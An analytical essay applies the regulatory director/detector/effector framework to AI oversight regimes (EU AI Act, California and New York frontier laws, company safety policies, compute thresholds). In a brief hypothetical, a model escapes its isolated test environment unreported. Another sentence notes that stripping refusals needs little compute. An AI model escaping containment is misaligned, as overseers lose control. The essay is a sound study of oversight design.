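# Director, detector and effector weaknesses in AI oversight regimes

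## Regulation as a control system with three components

AI oversight regimes are the rules, bodies and practices through which governments and companies try to keep the risks of artificial intelligence acceptable. The European Union's AI Act contains two, one for the most general and capable AI models and one for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, the companies that build those models publish their own safety policies, and some governments have required reports on the computing power used in training. Scholars of risk regulation usually analyse a regime, whatever the risk, as a control system with three components: a director, which sets the standard; a detector, which gathers information; and an effector, which changes behaviour that departs from the standard.

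### The control loop

The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, living things and organisations. The usual example is a thermostat set to 20°C. A thermometer measures the air in the room, and a switch compares the reading with the setting, turning the boiler on when the reading is too low and off when it is too high. *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics*, a web page on the work of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, describes the same kind of loop in more biological terms, with receptors that sense the state of a target, a control centre, and effectors that act on the target.

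Each part can fail while the others work. If the thermometer sticks at 25°C, the boiler stays off during a frost, even though the dial and boiler both work. If the boiler breaks, the room stays cold, even though the thermometer still shows the right temperature. And if someone has set the dial to 8°C, the people in the room are cold even though every part works.

*Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age* (Hood and Scott, 2000) treats control in general as keeping a system within a preferred subset of its possible states. The director chooses the preferred states, and the detector estimates the system's actual state. When that estimate falls outside the preferred set, the effector tries to bring the system back in. Colin Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance* sets out a version of this loop in which corrective action is based on conditions as the monitoring component detects them,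 so an error in the detector carries over to the effector.

The regulation of pesticide residues in food is a fuller example, because people and institutions replace the dial, the thermometer and the boiler. The director is the legal limit, together with the officials who set it. EU law sets a maximum residue level for each combination of pesticide and food, with a default of 0.01 mg of residue per kilogram of food where no specific level is set. The detector is a sampling programme in which inspectors take apples or lettuces from shops, wholesalers and border posts, and laboratories measure their residues. The effector is withdrawal from sale, backed by fines or refusal at the border.

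The components depend on one another more than this list suggests. Residue measurements are uncertain, so European control laboratories by convention allow for an error of 50 per cent before an authority takes action. The default legal limit is 0.01 mg/kg, but a reading of 0.015 passes because the true figure could be as low as 0.0075. Only a reading above 0.02 counts as a breach, so the detector's imprecision in effect doubles the limit for an official deciding whether to pull a batch off the shelves.

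Unlike people in a room with a thermostat, a grower or an importer may also have a motive to fool the measurement, and better laboratories would not remove that motive. Scott, in *A Meta-Regulatory Turn?*, argues that highly prescriptive rules often fail partly because people show considerable ingenuity in turning demands on them to their own advantage. Scott also worries that the standard itself may match the desired outcome poorly, even when everyone obeys it. Residue limits are a mild example. Officials base them largely on what correct spraying leaves on a crop, and check that the result is safe to eat, so a batch can exceed the limit and still harm nobody.

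### The framework of *The Government of Risk*

In *The government of risk*, Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin (2001) turned the loop into a method for comparing regimes. They applied it to nine risks in Britain to find out why governments regulate some risks aggressively and respond to others only modestly. They called the three components standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour-modification.

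They set these three components against two groups of features. Regime context is the setting in which regulators work: the type of risk, the public's preferences and attitudes, and the organised interests with a stake in the matter. Regime content is the regime's size (how much regulation there is), structure (how it is organised and with what resources) and style (the working conventions and attitudes of the people who run it). Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* reproduces the resulting grid, with the three components as columns and the six features as rows, giving eighteen cells to fill in for every risk. For pesticide residues, the cell for organised interests and information-gathering might list the supermarkets that test their own suppliers' produce, and the cell for style and behaviour-modification would record whether inspectors prefer speaking informally to an importer over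 prosecuting.

The grid separates standards from information gathering and enforcement because governments tend to announce new standards without adequate means of enforcing them. Scott recalls in *Regulating the Public Sector*, in a tribute to Hood, that regulatory scholars had noticed this habit long before the book appeared. Anyone who reads only the statute will miss the problem, because filling in the other two columns requires finding out who collects the information and what happens to offenders.

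The cases were well chosen because three of the hazards each came under two regimes in the same country, so differences in treatment could not simply reflect differences in chemistry. These hazards were radon, a natural radioactive gas, in homes and in workplaces; benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, from vehicle exhausts and other sources and at work; and pesticide residues in food and in drinking water. The other three cases were attacks by dangerous dogs outside the home, reoffending by convicted paedophiles, and deaths and injuries from motor vehicles on local roads.

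Hood and colleagues found substantial differences between the nine regimes and no uniform British approach. They concluded that broad theories of the age, such as the sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society", do not fully explain how or why countries regulate particular risks. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, an article from the same research, Hood and Rothstein (2001) compared the openness of regimes in six of these domains and found growing pressure for openness in only three: benzene, released sex offenders and pesticide residues. The regime for radon in homes started out rather closed, met no such pressure, and hardly changed.

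The sex-offender case shows how a detector develops. The British state once had no duty to collect systematic information on the whereabouts of released child abusers, and police, probation officers and housing staff rarely shared what little they had. The Sex Offenders Act of 1997 required the police to record names and addresses. This better information made officials easier to blame, so the agencies began to share information and responsibility and adopted formal checklists for assessing risk. Many officials told Hood and Rothstein that the checklists also served as a defence if an offender reoffended.

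Hood and Rothstein admit that they scored openness qualitatively, and a handful of British cases from the end of the twentieth century cannot establish how regulation works everywhere. But the study's few sharp contrasts within one country are enough to show that control varies between risks.

### Where the three labels come from

The terms "detector" and "effector" go back to Hood's earlier work. *Tools of Government* (Hood, 1983) separates the tools government uses to act on the world from those it uses to get information. Both kinds draw on four basic resources: nodality (a position at the centre of information networks), authority, treasure and organisation. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!*, a survey of such schemes, classes Hood's as cybernetic and describes it in terms of effectors and detectors. ICTlogy (2007), in notes on a lecture by Helen Margetts, who later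 revised the scheme with Hood, defines detectors as the instruments government uses to take in information and effectors as those it uses to try to make an impact on the outside world. The same resource can serve both purposes; legal authority, for example, allows an official to demand a firm's records and to forbid a sale.

"Director" is harder to trace. None of these accounts of the 1983 scheme includes it, perhaps because a catalogue of tools takes the purpose of using them as given. Scott's tribute has the full set, the "cybernetic trio of detectors, directors and effectors", but puts the phrase in quotation marks without giving its origin. According to Scott, Hood worked with Andrew Dunsire, another scholar of public administration, on applying cybernetics to public management, and both followed Stafford Beer, who had applied it to management in general. The trio may well have grown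 out of that collaboration, but its first use remains unclear. The safest reading is that the three labels are shorthand for the book's own terms: standard-setting (director), information-gathering (detector) and behaviour-modification (effector).

### Who holds the components

Unlike a thermostat, a regulatory regime seldom combines all three components in one unit, and Scott treats this separation as normal. In most wealthy countries, legislatures make the rules, a mixture of ministries, specialist agencies and private bodies monitors compliance, and only courts can impose formal penalties. The exception is the American independent agency, which often writes rules, checks compliance and punishes breaches itself.

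Dividing the components matters because each holder works by its own logic. Scott's example is a regulatory statute with criminal penalties. The legislature passes it to stop some harmful conduct, but judges apply the general principles of criminal law, which may require proof of intent and always require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Those principles protect defendants for good reasons unrelated to the conduct being regulated, and applying them strictly can frustrate the legislature's aim even when both institutions do their jobs competently.

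A component also does not need a public official to run it. Julia Black (2001), in *Decentring Regulation*, suggests defining regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others". The attempt must follow a stated standard or purpose and be intended to produce a result that is at least roughly specified. Firms, professions, trade associations and technical committees can make such an attempt without a government's involvement or approval. Because the definition requires intention, it excludes the unplanned effects of market forces and social customs on conduct.

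Black later added that regulation "may" involve standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour-modification, and chose "may" deliberately. On a strict cybernetic view, a system that lacks any one of the three does not exercise control at all. Black objects that such a definition makes success part of the meaning of regulation, so nobody could call an arrangement regulation until they had confirmed that it worked. On the looser wording, a body that sets standards but never checks whether anyone meets them is still regulating, though ineffectively, and the three components help to locate the fault.

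Hood and Scott, writing about the oversight of government bodies, define regulation more narrowly. They require the overseer to be at arm's length from the overseen and to hold an official mandate. An AI company's safety policy would fail the first test, because the people who apply it and the people it restrains have the same employer. It would fail the second if the company adopted it voluntarily. Even Black's wider definition fits such a policy a little awkwardly, because it is less obvious that senior managers are altering the behaviour of others when they bind themselves as well as their research teams. The wider definition is still more useful for AI, because companies do much of the testing of new models, and an account that left them out would miss a large part of the detector.

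Public and private control can also work in layers. Scott uses the term meta-regulation for the regulation of self-regulation, in which the state oversees private rules instead of writing its own. An EU directive on unfair commercial practices is an almost pure example. It sets no minimum content for trade associations' codes of conduct, but a trader who promises to follow a code and then breaks a firm commitment in it may be guilty of misleading customers, for which member states must provide penalties.

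### The AI regimes and their vocabulary

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable of these models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model.

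Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The speed of a chip or data centre is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Lawmakers use training compute as a rough stand-in for capability, partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

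The EU's regime for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its models, and providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers, who can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

The same Act has a separate regime for high-risk systems, which covers AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. The main duties fall on whoever puts the finished system on the market. They must manage its risks, keep records and, before release, assess it against the Act's requirements. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already checks toys and machinery, do most of the enforcement.

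California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, cover frontier models, the most capable of their time. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. California lets developers decide much of what their framework contains and penalises them if they don't follow it. This is meta-regulation, much like the EU's treatment of trade codes.

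Company safety policies include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each lists dangerous capabilities the company will test for, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Each also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to strengthen its safeguards or to stop.

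Compute reporting rules require notice to a government about large training runs, large computing clusters or the location of advanced chips. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required reports on training runs and clusters until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act contains a narrower duty. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk, or after the provider knows that it will. Compute reporting is closer to a single component than to a whole regime, because a report on a training run changes nothing until another rule gives an official a reason and the power to act on it.

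The table shows who holds each component.

| Regime | Director | Detector | Effector |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | EU legislature, Commission, drafters of the Code of Practice | Providers' own evaluations and reports; AI Office | Commission, through the AI Office |
| EU, high-risk systems | EU legislature, Commission, European standards bodies | Providers' own assessments; independent assessors in some cases; national authorities | National authorities |
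| California and New York frontier laws | State legislatures; developers, who write the frameworks | Developers' reports; whistleblowers; state agencies | State attorneys general |
| Company safety policies | Company leadership | Company test teams; outside evaluators by invitation | Company leadership |
| Compute reporting | The government that sets the threshold | Reports from developers and data-centre operators | Mostly other laws |

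Developers appear in the detector column of every row. An official who wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to start with the company that built it, whereas a food inspector can buy a lettuce in any shop and send it to a laboratory without asking the grower.

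## How to tell which component is weakest

Every AI regime relies on developers for information, much as tax offices rely on what taxpayers declare. This reliance does harm only if the information is missing or wrong, and better information helps only if somebody would act on it. The reliance alone therefore does not show that the detector is the weakest component in every regime.

The weakest component of a regime is the one whose improvement would most raise the chance that somebody corrects a dangerous departure from the standard. "Departure" must include dangerous conduct that the regime exists to prevent but its written rules miss. Otherwise no standard could be too narrow, because any conduct the rules missed would count as compliance.

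### Missing, under-resourced and unused powers

A component can be weak because the law withholds a power, because the people who hold the power lack staff or skill, or because they choose not to use it.

Before 1974, British factory inspectors were limited by the law they enforced. *Mobilizing risk* (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015) recounts how a century of piecemeal statutes had produced detailed rules for particular hazards, and inspectors could not demand more than those rules required. They could not insist that a mechanically fed factory saw be fully enclosed, even where this would have made workers much safer at small cost, yet the law required multiple guards on powered saws in fenced-off museum displays. Millions of people worked in industries that no safety statute covered, so hiring more inspectors would not have helped them. The remedy was the Health and Safety at Work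 Act 1974, which gave employers a general duty to protect their employees so far as is "reasonably practicable".

Thirty years later, inspection in English sea fisheries was short of resources. Inspectors could check boats and landings, but *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) reports that they had funding to check only a very small proportion of either. The quota system therefore relied on crews to report their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive.

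Unused powers are harder to document because inaction leaves few records. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory effectiveness II*, give the example of nanomaterials, for which regulators failed to adapt their existing provisions on health, safety and the environment. The same chapter traces regulators' failures to corruption, capture (when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees) and incompetence. Corruption and capture can explain why an official leaves a power unused, whereas incompetence is a lack of skill. Officials can also have more respectable reasons for holding back, such as doubt about winning in court.

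Any of the three components can have any of these defects. For instance, a standard-setting body may have the power to update a threshold but never do it. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a remedy, because a bigger budget won't help an office that has no legal power to act, nor will a new statute help one that ignores the statute it already has.

### An illustrative model

Suppose that a developer does something dangerous. Let s be the chance that the standard covers the conduct, d the chance that the detector picks up conduct the standard covers, and e the chance that the effector corrects it after detection. The chance of correction is then

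s × d × e

If s = 0.8, d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the product is 0.08, so this regime corrects eight of every hundred dangerous departures. These numbers are hypothetical.

Adding 0.1 to d raises the result to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12. Adding 0.1 to e instead gives 0.096, and adding it to s gives 0.09. Raising the lowest factor helps most because the gain per unit is the product of the other two factors. For d that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, against 0.16 for e and 0.1 for s. Improving detection helps most here because the rest of the loop works comparatively well and can use the improvement.

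Reliability engineers reason in the same way about machines whose parts must all work. In his lecture slides *Component Importance*, Rausand ranks parts by a measure that the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. The measure is the rate at which the system's reliability changes as one part's reliability changes and the others stay fixed. When every part must work, the least reliable part always ranks first.

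When parts back each other up, the same improvement helps more if it goes to the stronger part. Suppose two independent channels feed the detector: company tests that catch half of all dangerous departures and whistleblowers who reveal a fifth. Together they catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Raising the company tests' catch rate by 0.1 brings the total to 0.68, but raising the whistleblowers' rate by 0.1 brings it only to 0.65. The weakest-link rule therefore applies between director, detector and effector, but not to the several sources inside one detector.

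Cost can also change which component should be improved first. If ten points of detection cost €40 million in laboratories and specialists, and ten points of correction cost €10 million in lawyers, then spending €10 million on the detector yields a gain of 0.01, while spending it on the effector yields 0.016. The detector is still the weakest component, but the effector should get the money first. With these values of d and e, correction takes priority once a point of detection costs more than two and a half times as much as a point of correction. Baldwin and Black make the same argument about risks, advising regulators to spend where a given sum reduces risk most rather than automatically on the highest risk.

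There may also be a limit to how much a component can be improved. Rausand's slides define "credible improvement potential" as the gain from replacing a part with the best version anyone can realistically build. If the science of testing models allowed d to reach only 0.25, better detection could add at most 0.02, while raising e to 0.9 would add 0.064.

Nobody can measure s, d and e precisely for an AI regime, but identifying the weakest component requires only their order. An analyst who is confident that detection fails more often than either coverage or correction does not need to know whether d is 0.1 or 0.3, although the case for spending money on detection may depend on that difference.

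### When one component affects another

Multiplying the components gives the right result even if they influence one another, because d counts only conduct that the standard covers and e counts only conduct that someone has detected. It is riskier to assume that one factor can change while the others stay the same. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's measure, in the form used here, does not work for parts that depend on one another, as when a single cause disables several at once.

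Regulated firms create such dependence because they anticipate what the regulator will do. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million. This is the AI Act's main ceiling for providers of general-purpose models. If the chance of detection is 0.2, and the chance that detection leads to the full fine is 0.5, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × €600 million = €60 million. If compliance costs €100 million, a company that cared only about money would break the rule. Raising the chance that detection leads to the full fine to 0.9 increases the expected fine to €108 million, and the same company would comply.

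In the simple model, that rise in e increases the chance of correction from 0.08 to 0.144. The model leaves out departures the company avoids because it expects a penalty, so it understates the effector's value.

A weak effector can also keep information from the detector. Suppose a company has had an incident that it must report, and reporting will cost it €80 million in delays and repairs. If the expected cost of staying silent is €60 million, the company can expect to save €20 million by not reporting. An outsider would see the missing report and blame the detector, although the weak effector is the cause.

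Real firms do not act on this calculation alone. *Risk Regulation, Management and Compliance*, a report by Baldwin, Hutter and Rothstein for a British hospital inquiry, lists reputation, a sense of responsibility and pressures inside the organisation among the influences on compliance, along with cost and the perceived likelihood of detection, which may be far from the true one. The €60 million is therefore better read as a measure of the incentive than as a prediction.

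A stronger effector can also weaken the detector. Baldwin and Black point out that a policy of prosecution may alienate firms and stop them from volunteering information. If tougher enforcement raised e from 0.5 to 0.7 but the regulator lost so many voluntary disclosures that d fell from 0.2 to 0.12, the chance of correction would drop from 0.08 to about 0.067. Whether a stronger effector helps or harms the detector thus depends on how much of the information is voluntary and whether a firm that stays silent risks exposure from another source.

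The director can weaken the detector by failing to set clear priorities. When the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examined fisheries enforcement in 2003, it found that the inspectorates had no clear set of priorities or outcomes to work from. Inspectors who do not know which breaches matter cannot look for them efficiently, even if they board more boats.

### Assigning the fault in hard cases

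Suppose a statute requires developers to report incidents that injure someone. During a test, a model escapes from its isolated computing environment but nobody is hurt, so the developer reports nothing and the authority never learns of the escape. The developer has obeyed the law, so the fault is in the statute's definition of an incident, even though it looks like a failure of detection. The director is at fault if the information would not have reached the authority even if everyone had done what the law required.

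Under that check, every weakness could be traced to the director, since a legislature is ultimately responsible for every gap in a statute. To avoid this, duties should count as part of the director, and powers as part of the component that would use them. If a law doesn't require developers to report near misses, the director is weak. If it requires reports but gives officials no right to inspect the logs, the detector is weak. If officials can inspect the logs but can't order a change, the effector is weak.

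Sometimes a rule cannot be broken. *Regulatory Regimes for Disruptive IT* (Clarke, 2025) describes an exemption in Australia's Privacy Act for media organisations that publicly commit themselves to published privacy standards. The Act sets no minimum content for the standards, so the exemption imposes no substantive requirement that an organisation could break. A clean record under such an exemption is therefore not evidence that the detector or the effector works. Nor is a clean record evidence of this when a firm practises what Baldwin, Hutter and Rothstein call "creative compliance", keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

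Other cases look like failures of enforcement when the problem is weak evidence. A food authority lets a pesticide reading somewhat above the limit pass because its measurements are too imprecise to prove a breach, not because it is timid. If a willing and well-equipped enforcer could not have acted on the information it received, the weakness is probably in the detector.

When one component fails because of another, the assessment should name both. If a company conceals an incident because it expects no penalty, the detector has failed, but the cause is a weak effector, and buying better monitoring may cost more than strengthening the effector.

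An absence of fines is harder to interpret because it has several possible explanations, though each leaves different evidence. It may mean that firms comply, that the authority cannot see breaches, that it sees them and does nothing, or that officials settle matters by persuasion. The regulatory scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended starting with persuasion in their "enforcement pyramid" in the 1990s, in which a regulator begins with advice and moves up through warnings and civil penalties to prosecution and the loss of a licence. As Scott explains the theory, a regulator that can credibly threaten the most severe sanctions should be able to do most of its work with the mildest measures.

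| Explanation for the absence of fines | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Firms comply | Random or independent checks find few breaches |
| The authority cannot see breaches | Journalists, researchers or whistleblowers reveal breaches on which the authority had no file |
| The authority is unwilling to act | Its files record breaches, but no order, warning or change of conduct followed |
| The authority corrects conduct informally | Letters or meetings come before documented changes in what firms do |

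A regime whose penalties took effect last month has no enforcement record to interpret, and a complex investigation can take years. In English fisheries, even the regulator could not have filled in the table, because the number of undetected offences was "impossible to determine", according to the audit office.

### Which evidence counts for most

There are five kinds of evidence about AI regimes: the legal text, staffing, compliance scores, incidents and the enforcement record. Baldwin and Black offer a way to order them by distinguishing measures of input (such as the number of inspectors), process (whether people followed procedures), output (whether a programme met its specific goals) and outcome (whether the regime achieved its broad purpose). Regulators often collect input and process measures, although output and outcome measures are better evidence of whether a regime works.

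An experiment in India shows how far apart these measures can be. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants, assigning the extra inspections at random. The change succeeded by process measures. These plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but their compliance rose only slightly.

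The likely reason was poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information on plants' pollution. Doubling the number of inspectors may therefore fall far short of doubling d.

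The most informative evidence about an AI regime is an incident that someone has traced through the whole loop, establishing whether the rules covered it, who knew and when, and what changed afterwards. Such an incident involves an actual danger and shows where the loop broke. But known incidents are only those that some detector caught, and a few dramatic cases may not be typical.

The enforcement record ranks second. A single completed case proves that all three components can work together, but an empty record is as ambiguous as the table suggests. Compliance scores, in which outsiders grade companies against a list of commitments, rank third. They allow comparison between firms, but many are based on what companies publish, so a well-written policy can score highly even if nobody follows it. Staffing ranks fourth because it is only an input, and the legal text ranks last because it records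 what officials may do rather than what they have done.

This order holds for evidence that a component works, but the items at the bottom of the list are the most reliable evidence that it cannot work. If a statute contains no power to stop a release, the gap is clear without any record of incidents, and an office with no technical staff will not evaluate models this year. Strong evidence of failure is therefore much easier to find than strong evidence of success, which biases any assessment of young regimes towards pessimism.

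### Can law steer companies at all?

Some theorists reject the idea that regulators can simply set a standard and bring conduct into line with it. Drawing on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, the legal scholar Gunther Teubner treats law, politics and the economy as separate systems, each of which responds to the others only in its own terms. Law classifies conduct as legal or illegal, while a business may treat a legal demand only as a cost. Teubner's "regulatory trilemma" names three ways intervention can fail: the target system does not respond to the law, the law damages that system, or the law loses its own coherence. In AI, a duty to assess risk might therefore produce documents that satisfy lawyers but leave the engineering unchanged.

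If this were always true, e would stay near zero whatever powers a legislature granted. But Teubner allows that systems can fit together, as contract law and market exchange do, which he calls structural coupling. The resulting advice is to work through a firm's own management instead of issuing detailed commands.

Renate Mayntz, another German sociologist, replies more directly, as Black (2002) reports in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*. Mayntz accepts that highly organised sectors may resist political control, but attributes this to identifiable actors using their power and capacity for collective action, rather than to the closed nature of social systems. This account is far more useful for diagnosing a regime, because investigators can identify which lobby is blocking an inspection power and why, and a legislature can try to outvote it. The Indian results also count against the strong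 version of the theory, since well-aimed inspections reduced pollution from factories, which are clearly economic organisations.

### Learning and meta-regulation

Scott's objection is milder. Each of the bodies that share control of a regime has something the others need, so Scott suggests that learning about one another's capacities and motives is as useful to them as attempting control. Meta-regulation, the regulation of self-regulation, is the form of oversight that best fits this view. Under Clarke's more demanding definition, the law requires a firm to satisfy broad principles and to show that it does.

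One of Scott's examples is the British advertising industry's Advertising Standards Authority, which grew out of concern for advertising's reputation. Successive governments pressed it to develop its codes and complaint handling, and eventually added statutory powers over broadcast advertising to its voluntary role in print. The attractions of self-regulation are industry knowledge, support from the firms concerned and a lower cost to the state. Scott acknowledges the risks of self-interest and cartels, and adds that researchers do not yet understand well when such regimes work. Clarke considers self-regulation without real public backing close to valueless in many cases for the people it is supposed to protect.

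Meta-regulation keeps the three components but puts one control loop inside another. In the inner loop, the firm writes its rules, tests its products and corrects its own conduct. In the outer loop, the state sets requirements for the inner loop, checks whether it works and steps in if it does not. Either loop can fail at any of its three points. In the Australian media exemption, for example, the outer loop has hardly any director. Learning also needs all three components, because an agency that wants to improve its rules must have a purpose to judge them by, information about results and the ability to change them.

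The product s × d × e describes a regime at one moment and leaves out change over time, which the advocates of learning are right to consider. Baldwin and Black divide enforcement into five tasks, and two of them, assessing performance and modifying the approach, concern how a regime changes. A regime that corrects 8 per cent of dangerous departures and revises its rules every year may soon overtake one that corrects 10 per cent but never revises its rules, particularly where the technology changes within months.

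### Can the components be judged apart?

The last group of doubts concerns where to draw the boundaries between components. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe an automated production line on which people check the finished goods. One can treat this as a machine plus a separate inspection that rejects faulty products, or as a single system that includes the people. They regard the choice as a management decision with practical consequences. They also argue that oversight meant to prevent failures depends on control, meaning measures that act before or during a system's operation. For example, finding a dangerous flaw through pre-release testing prevents nothing unless someone can then fix the model or hold it back. If a detector's value depends on the effector behind it, scoring them separately may seem artificial.

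Hood and colleagues argued for studying whole regimes because one can take the parts separately, see how they interact, and find that different forces shaped different parts of the same regime. Demeritt and colleagues supply an example. British law on food safety and on safety at work set very different goals. A food business has an absolute duty not to sell food that injures health, whereas an employer may lawfully run a risk that would be unreasonably expensive to remove. Yet a government-commissioned review in 2005 presented both regimes as models of risk-based inspection and enforcement. The two regimes had sharply different standards but checked and enforced them in much the same way, which would be hard to explain if the components could only change together.

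Lodge (2009), in *The Public Management of Risk*, also recommends setting out the components one by one, but examining each through competing worldviews, because every view of risk has blind spots. This caution applies to the attribution rules above, because someone who trusts markets and someone who trusts public authority may agree that a company received no fine and still disagree about whether the effector failed.

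The separation between components is most convincing where different institutions are responsible for them, and least convincing in a company's own safety policy. In a company, the same executives may set the capability threshold, pay for the tests and decide on the release, so one commercial pressure can weaken all three components at once. This makes it harder to be confident about which component is weakest than it would be in a regime divided between a legislature, an agency and a court.

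## Setting standards: which models the rules cover

Good inspectors and lawyers make no difference if the rules don't bind the company that does something dangerous. The factor s, the chance that the standard covers the conduct, therefore depends first on whom the regime binds. The EU's high-risk regime selects systems by their use, so it covers a hiring tool but not a chess program, whatever their size. This works badly for the most advanced models, because a single model may have thousands of uses. Legislators have instead selected these models mainly by training compute.

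### The thresholds and their legal effect

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the AI Act's wording as of July 2026, classes a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

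A provider can contest this presumption when it notifies the European Commission that a model has exceeded the threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider, who can submit benchmark results or forecasts to show that the model is less capable than the leading models. A provider can't rebut the presumption by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the Commission treats the underlying risk as still present. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it accepts the provider's arguments.

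The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that designation is meant for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. The criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. In a separate set of answers, the European Commission also mentions test results, the number of users and access to tools. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore still come under the full regime, but only once the Commission informs its provider.

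California's compute threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions for training but sold little would stay in the lighter category, even if its model were the best in the world. Developers can't rebut the compute threshold because it is part of a definition, and the statute lets no one designate models below it.

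New York adopted the same thresholds after amending its RAISE Act. An earlier State Senate version combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a compute-cost threshold of $100 million. It also covered any model made by distilling a frontier model, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits both the cost threshold and the distillation clause. The amendment also defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, and the threshold is again $500 million. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

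### Counting the operations

In symbols, the rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, for N parameters and D training tokens. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

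C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU threshold but less than a fifth of California's. With the same data, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N should be the number used.

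The legal count of training compute includes more than this formula. The Commission counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Testing, failed experiments and the training of a parent model used in distillation do not count. The two state laws count the original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

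The Commission also uses compute to indicate when someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the original training compute, which for the model above would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing a model's trained refusals can take a tiny fraction of that, which would put the modification below the threshold. A dangerous modification that used little compute might still qualify, because the underlying question is whether it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

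### The argument that compute is a failing trigger

Under *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. The argument against using compute as a threshold is that it becomes a worse predictor as the technology changes.

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If this requirement falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C operations today will need less than a threshold T after ln(C/T) / ln g years. Suppose that g is 3 and that a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Developers could then achieve it with less compute than California's threshold in about a year and a half, and less than the EU's in about three and a half years.

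The falling price of AI is compatible with the efficiency premise, but it doesn't measure g. The price of reaching a given test score reflects the cost of running models, which can fall while training compute rises. If a developer halves the number of parameters and triples the training data, each token costs half as much to produce, but training compute (6ND) rises by half. Cheaper chips also lower the price of a given score without changing the number of operations in training.

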